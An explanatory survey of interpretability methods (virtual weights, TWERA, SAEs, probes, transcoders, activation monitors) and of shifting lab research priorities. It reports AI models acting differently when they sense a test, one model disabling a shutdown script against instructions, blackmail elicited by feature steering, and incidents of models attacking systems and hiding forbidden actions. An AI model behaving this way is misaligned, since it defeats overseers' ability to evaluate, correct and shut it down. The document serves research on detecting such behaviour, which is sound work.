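An attribution graph shows that one feature affected another on one prompt. To learn a general rule, researchers can examine the part of the link that is the same on every prompt, which is the dot product of the source feature's summed decoder vectors with the target feature's encoder vector. Ameisen and colleagues call this the virtual weight, Vᵢⱼ, for source feature i and target feature j. Unlike an edge weight in an attribution graph, it excludes effects carried by attention heads.

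Researchers have found some sensible rules in virtual weights. For example, features for harmful requests receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. But most of the links are hard to understand. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights for a "say a game name" feature, many linked it to features with no clear connection to games.

They attribute much of this to interference, the accidental links that superposition creates between features. If a source feature writes along (0.6, 0.8) and a target feature reads along (1, 0), the virtual weight between them is 0.6 whether or not the link is useful. If the two features are never active together, the link never contributes to the target's activity.

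One remedy is to study only features that are active on a narrow task, which is what made the weights behind two-digit addition readable. Another is to give more weight to pairs that are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use two versions, expected residual attribution (ERA) and target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

ERA = E[1(aⱼ > 0) aᵢ] × Vᵢⱼ

TWERA = (E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]) × Vᵢⱼ

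E is an average over many tokens, and 1(aⱼ > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. TWERA gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often harder to interpret.

In this example, the target feature, "say a game name", is active on two of ten tokens, with activations of 4 and 1. A chess feature has activations of 3 and 2 on those tokens and is inactive on the other eight. A tax-law feature is active on only one of those eight. The table also includes a feature that completely suppresses the target whenever it is active.

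| Source feature | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| Tax law | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppressor | −2 | 0 | 0 |

For the chess feature, the average in the ERA formula is (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5, and multiplying by the weight of 0.5 gives 0.25. For TWERA, the average product is (4 × 3 + 1 × 2)/10 = 1.4, and the target's average activation is 0.5. Dividing 1.4 by 0.5 gives 2.8, and multiplying by the weight of 0.5 gives 1.4. The correction removes the tax-law feature's weight, even though it was larger than the chess feature's.

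The suppressor also gets zero, although its link may be the most important of the three. It always keeps the target off, so the two are never active together, and the formulas treat the link like interference. A single graph has the same problem with silent features.

TWERA can also rank very weak links highly. A source with a weight of 0.05 would score 2, more than chess, if its activation were 40 whenever the target was active. Ameisen and colleagues found many tiny virtual weights with large TWERA values. In these cases, the ranking depends more on which features occur together than on how strongly they are connected.

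### Finding the weights that do useful work

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that the team developed attribution graphs primarily to avoid interference. Each graph covers a single prompt and includes only the features active on it, so it leaves out links between features that never occur together.

One experiment trained a small network to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and then recover them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, so any connection between different features is interference. When two copies were trained from different random seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights wouldn't have separated them.

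Olah and colleagues consider defining interference either as the difference between a model's weights and the ones it would ideally have, or as the weights whose removal doesn't increase the loss. Neither definition is practical for a large model. A dictionary with 30 million features has hundreds of trillions of possible pairs, so researchers need substitutes that take less computation, such as ERA and TWERA.

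Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, identified specific interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", the last token before the "E" is "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight can only make predictions worse, but other paths usually outweigh it.

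To find weights that affect the output, they estimated how much the model's next-token probabilities would change without each weight. For a weight that adds directly to the logits, this estimate, the weight's effectiveness, is half the variance of its contributions to them, with each token weighted by its probability. If a weight adds 3 to the logit of one token, and that token has a probability of 40%, the effectiveness is ½ × 9 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.08. If the token's probability is 0.01%, the effectiveness is about 0.00045. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and raised "E" to second place.

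Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights increased the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% increased it by less than 0.1. But writing out every virtual weight had expanded the model from 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million, so the remaining 15% still amounted to about 50 million weights. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights reduced the loss on average, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

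Effectiveness also only partly separates useful weights from harmful ones. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly useful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of both. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading a model's general rules, and that a better set of basic units would probably help more than a better filter.

Interference also affects SAE features, because it comes from superposition rather than from the design of transcoders. Bricken and colleagues' 2023 SAE features already showed signs of it in their links to the output. Researchers seldom encountered the problem in SAE-based circuits inside a model, because those circuits had no fixed links through MLP layers to examine. Transcoders provide such links, so researchers have to work out which ones the model uses.

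## Deciding when tracing a circuit is worth the cost

Many questions about a model can be answered with less work than an attribution graph requires. Someone has to train the transcoders, and a person may then need one to two hours to label and group the features in a single graph. The result is a hypothesis that still has to pass an intervention test.

The choice of tool depends mostly on whether the question is about which concept is active (does the model treat this conversation as a test?) or about the steps between concepts (how does it get from "Dallas" to "Austin"?). The table compares the main options.

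| Tool | Question it suits | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed prompts and the model's written reasoning | What in the input drives the behaviour? | Only the model's text | The written reasoning may not match the real process |
| Linear probe or steering vector | Is a concept I can already name active? | Examples with and without the concept | It may pick up something that merely accompanies the concept |
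| SAE features | Which concepts are active, including ones I haven't thought of? | A trained SAE and time to read many features | Missing features, and general features with gaps |
| PLT graph | Which steps led to this answer? | A transcoder for every layer, labelling and interventions | Error nodes, fixed attention and long chains of repeated features |
| CLT graph | Which steps led to this answer, when a PLT graph is too long to read? | A CLT, which takes much more compute per feature | Error nodes, fixed attention and skipped steps |

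Researchers can estimate the compute for each option, but they know much less about how long the analysis takes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues assessed the state of circuit research in 2025 with researchers from Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. They left open how the field could measure the time between noticing a new behaviour and confirming a correct explanation of it.

### Finding out which concept is active

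A researcher who can name the concept in advance can collect examples with and without it. A linear probe uses them to learn a direction w and a bias b, and the concept counts as active when w · x + b is above zero. A steering vector is simpler still. For a model that may know when it is being tested, it could be the difference between two activations:

v = x_test − x_real

Subtracting a multiple of v from the model's activations should make the model less likely to think that it is in a test.

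In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour (actions that go against what the developers intend) unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. According to Nanda's December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Anthropic's researchers compared activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted the difference. Misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of the test, so 8% is a rough figure, but the method made the evaluation usable again.

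Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that SAE features did no better than steering vectors at this task. Their interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs. At first the team mainly tried to lower reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, and it learned little about whether SAEs were useful. It learned far more from practical tasks. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, because its parts were interpretable, but it generally didn't. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, or removing particular knowledge from a model.

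Feature absorption may explain some of these results. A probe is trained on labelled examples of the distinction it has to make, whereas an SAE is trained without labels, and its feature for that distinction may fail to activate on some examples where it should.

SAEs did much better when researchers didn't know in advance what to look for. Researchers used them to discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and to find a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. Nanda calls SAEs "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses. Google DeepMind's team still gave SAE research a lower priority because it thought the method was too limited to justify the field's effort.

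For the question about tests, a researcher should start with a probe and check it on kinds of test missing from its training examples. Subtracting the probe's direction from the model's activations shows whether the concept also affects behaviour. An SAE is worth examining if the probe fails or the model behaves strangely for a reason nobody can identify.

Since 2026, researchers have had other ways to search without a list of concepts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was in an evaluation but didn't say so.

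A description in plain English is much quicker to read than a list of features. But training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, not directly for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. Even an accurate description of one activation doesn't show which earlier steps produced it.

The Jacobian lens is a lighter tool than circuit tracing, and it reads out the concepts a model represents at a given layer. It applies one linear map per layer, which researchers compute by averaging Jacobians over many token positions. Because the Jacobians at some positions are very noisy, an improved version that Anthropic described in October 2026 groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In Anthropic's evaluations, this version was more reliable than the original at finding the intermediate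 concepts in a model's reasoning. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists the lens, natural language autoencoders and circuit tracing among the tools on the same public site, so a researcher can try the quicker ones first.

### SAEs at Anthropic after the switch

Anthropic kept using SAEs after it adopted transcoders to trace circuits. In its June 2026 research update, it calls SAEs a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour. Its researchers typically start with conversations in which a model did something concerning and look for important SAE features that were active. These features often represent general tendencies, such as distress or awareness of being tested. The researchers can then use a feature as a probe on other conversations, or build an attribution graph to study the behaviour more fully.

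Reading SAE features is difficult because there are so many of them. An SAE with 100 active features per token produces 50,000 feature activations for a 500-token reply, and many of them concern syntax or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the residual stream over a whole conversation turn and trained an SAE on the averages, so the same reply has only 100 active features.

Researchers compared ordinary SAEs with turn-averaged SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant incorrectly answered 95. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was related to incorrect answers in number puzzles.

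Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the features in two tests. In the first, it used a turn's features to pick that turn out of ten candidates. It was right 95% of the time with ordinary features and 74% with turn-averaged ones, compared with 10% for guessing. In the second, it judged the turn-averaged features to be the more complete description of the turn 77% of the time. Ordinary features often contain exact phrases from the text, which make a turn easy to identify but give little information about what happened in it. Turn-averaged features are suited to a first look at a long conversation, while ordinary features are better for finding the words that mattered.

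A feature with the right label may still have no effect on the answer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner give an example in Anthropic's May 2026 update, using features from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). When Claude is asked for the colour of grass, two features activate that both respond to "green" and promote green-related tokens. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

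The two features connect to different later features when the connections are ranked by TWERA, which adjusts virtual weights for how often features are active together. The feature that changes the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other connects to features for hex codes, which represent colours on web pages. Suppressing this second feature does change Claude's answer when Claude is asked for the hex value of green, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

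Goel and colleagues tested the idea on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one that did. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. With only the text that most activated each feature, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance. The score improved to 0.446 when Opus also saw the tokens each feature promotes, to 0.381 when it saw the linked features instead, and to 0.355 when it saw all three. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 would put the right feature between second and third place on average.

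The gain is modest and comes from a small test, but it has a practical use. In an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers had several features related to desperation and wanted to know which could lead the model to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Only one had links to features for acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Amplifying that feature made the model commit blackmail, while amplifying the others had no effect. Listing a feature's links takes much less work than building a full attribution graph, and sometimes the list is enough to choose which feature to test.

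### Finding out how the model computed an answer

A graph may be unnecessary even for explaining why a model did something. Nanda and colleagues investigated a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal. According to its instructions, asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when directly asked to allow the shutdown.

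The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. That settled whether the behaviour was a sign of misalignment, so they stopped there. Tracing features through a model of that size would have taken far longer and might have added nothing useful.

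Changing the prompt works less well when two internal mechanisms would produce the same text. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model may write "an" because it has already planned the word "accountant", or simply because "an" is likely after such a sentence.

A probe that finds "accountant" in the model's activations can't decide between these explanations, because models often contain information that they don't use. Hanna and Ameisen therefore built PLT graphs. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting fed features that promote "accountant", which in turn activated features for saying "a" or "an". The graph suggested three experiments:

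1. Switch off the planning features on sentences that the model completes correctly. The models then did worse on sentences that needed "an".
2. Multiply those features by five on sentences that the model gets wrong. This greatly improved performance on "an", while amplifying random features didn't help.
3. Repeat the changes with all other features frozen, so that the planning features can affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker.

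The third experiment needed the graph most. It shows that the planned word influences "an" largely through other features, such as those for saying "a" or "an", so the model isn't just promoting a token that resembles "accountant". None of these changes had much effect on sentences that needed "a", which is the more common article and probably the model's default.

This ability also depended on model size. The two smallest models in the study always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had planning features too, but far fewer of these features were active when the models failed. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned the rest of the line around it. Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned lines this way in Lindsey and colleagues'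 original study, so a mechanism found in one model may be missing from another.

### What the open tools made possible

Hanna and Ameisen used a public library for this work. Anthropic announced it in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* on 29 May 2025, two months after the original papers. Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library in an Anthropic fellowship programme, and Decode Research built an interface for it on Neuronpedia. Users could make graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, label and share them, and change features to test a hypothesis. The Gemma graphs used transcoders already trained for Gemma Scope, so users could skip training, the most resource-intensive step.

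EleutherAI released its own version as a separate library, and Goodfire built one for internal use. By the time of the joint assessment, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

In that assessment, Lindsey and colleagues report that the new versions reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma 2 2B answers the Dallas question partly through Texas features and partly through direct links from Dallas to Austin, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Researchers also found new mechanisms, such as features in Llama 3.2 1B that track where a clause ends. This is ambiguous in a fragment such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause, as in "the file was discarded". Altering these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

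Some graphs were harder to interpret. Models seemed to find a rhyme for "bent" by combining a dedicated rhyme feature with features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es". The models may add up several rough rules, or the transcoder may have split one rule into pieces. Goodfire's study of how GPT-2 chooses a later year also found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

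The joint assessment describes each graph as an execution trace, a record of one run of a program. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry-like operations, but the graphs show only lookup features. A researcher who wants to find a general algorithm therefore has to compare many prompts or test a specific idea about how the model represents the problem.

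Lindsey and colleagues also found that error nodes were often "simply too prevalent" for them to trace the important parts of a circuit. When this happens, a researcher can try another dictionary or another prompt, or go back to testing a specific hypothesis.

### Choosing between PLTs and CLTs

The joint assessment compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on GPT-2. Both had roughly the same total number of weights, so the PLTs had about four times as many features. Across 260 prompts, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores when at most a few hundred features were active per token, though PLTs were "not dramatically worse".

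Skipping a real step can also raise a CLT's score, because a shorter path has fewer places for error nodes to enter. PLTs are therefore the better starting point for testing whether an intermediate step exists, as with "an accountant". They also take less compute to train and are already available for several open models. A CLT is worth trying if the PLT graph consists mostly of repeated features, or if its errors add up over so many layers that the path can no longer be traced.

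Low reconstruction error is a poor reason to choose a dictionary for circuit tracing. Skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path around the features, had lower error than ordinary per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 but no better replacement scores. The researchers suspect that the linear path also carries forward errors from earlier layers. They also trained the transcoders further to keep the whole model's predictions close to the original's. This reduced the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

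Lindsey and colleagues recommend that people who train their own transcoders train with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then prune the extra ones. Combining sparsity in training with pruning afterwards gave better results than relying entirely on either.

Using the model's own neurons would require no extra training. In the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. He blames the confusing neurons in the vision model Inception v1 on its architecture and weak tools. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function if you count their positive and negative activity separately.

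If that holds up, neuron circuits like those of Arora and colleagues could become the natural first choice. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considers the work important but the excitement overdone, and points out that the 90% isn't directly comparable with the much lower figures from earlier studies. A neuron with one main function may also have minor ones that could matter on a particular prompt.

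### Two laboratories change their priorities

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what they call pragmatic interpretability, partly because of its experience with SAEs. They argue that a project should start from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and measure progress on a task with an objective result. Researchers should try prompting, probes and steering before anything more elaborate. They still think attribution graphs should be "a standard tool" for someone who already has trained CLTs and can make graphs easily.

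The main argument for this approach is that practical tasks give researchers feedback on their methods, as they had given the team about SAEs. Nanda and colleagues also argue that interpretability's practical successes so far have come from very incomplete understanding, and that a nearly full understanding of a network still seems far away. If advanced AI arrives soon, methods that need full understanding may come too late.

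One objection is that nobody can predict which basic research will matter. A commenter on the post argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have justified their work by its later uses, and that demanding practical uses steers people away from deep discoveries. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements, so researchers should generally prefer them if they can reduce the risks enough. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. They think the field already does too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most.

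A measurable task can also be misleading. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay written in response, criticises keeping interpretability's tools while judging them by a chosen downstream metric. Nanda and colleagues themselves warn that a lie detector that responds only when a model openly considers lying could score very well and still miss a model that deceives more carefully. Someone who understood how the model decides to deceive would be more likely to notice this gap, which is a good argument for continuing some circuit research even when simpler tools perform better on the task.

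Anthropic announced its own change a year later, on 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding neural networks fully, by "decomposing them into interpretable components" and describing how the components interact. Over the past year, it had turned toward research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward describing models at other levels of abstraction. He wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult.

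That judgement is about explaining a whole model. The earlier programme he describes covers SAEs as much as transcoders and attribution graphs, so the difficulty of completing it isn't a reason to prefer either approach. Nor does that difficulty show whether a graph is worth making to explain a single important answer.

Much of Lindsey's reasoning is about urgency, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Lindsey finds that translating activations into text is proving workable, and tools that do this are becoming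 the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs on deployed models. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Anthropic's researchers also increasingly have to explain incidents, such as models attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation drove the decision. A text description or an SAE feature may show what the model was "thinking". To find out what drove the decision, investigators can change the situation and run the model again. They need a circuit only if they have to know how the situation led to the decision inside the model.
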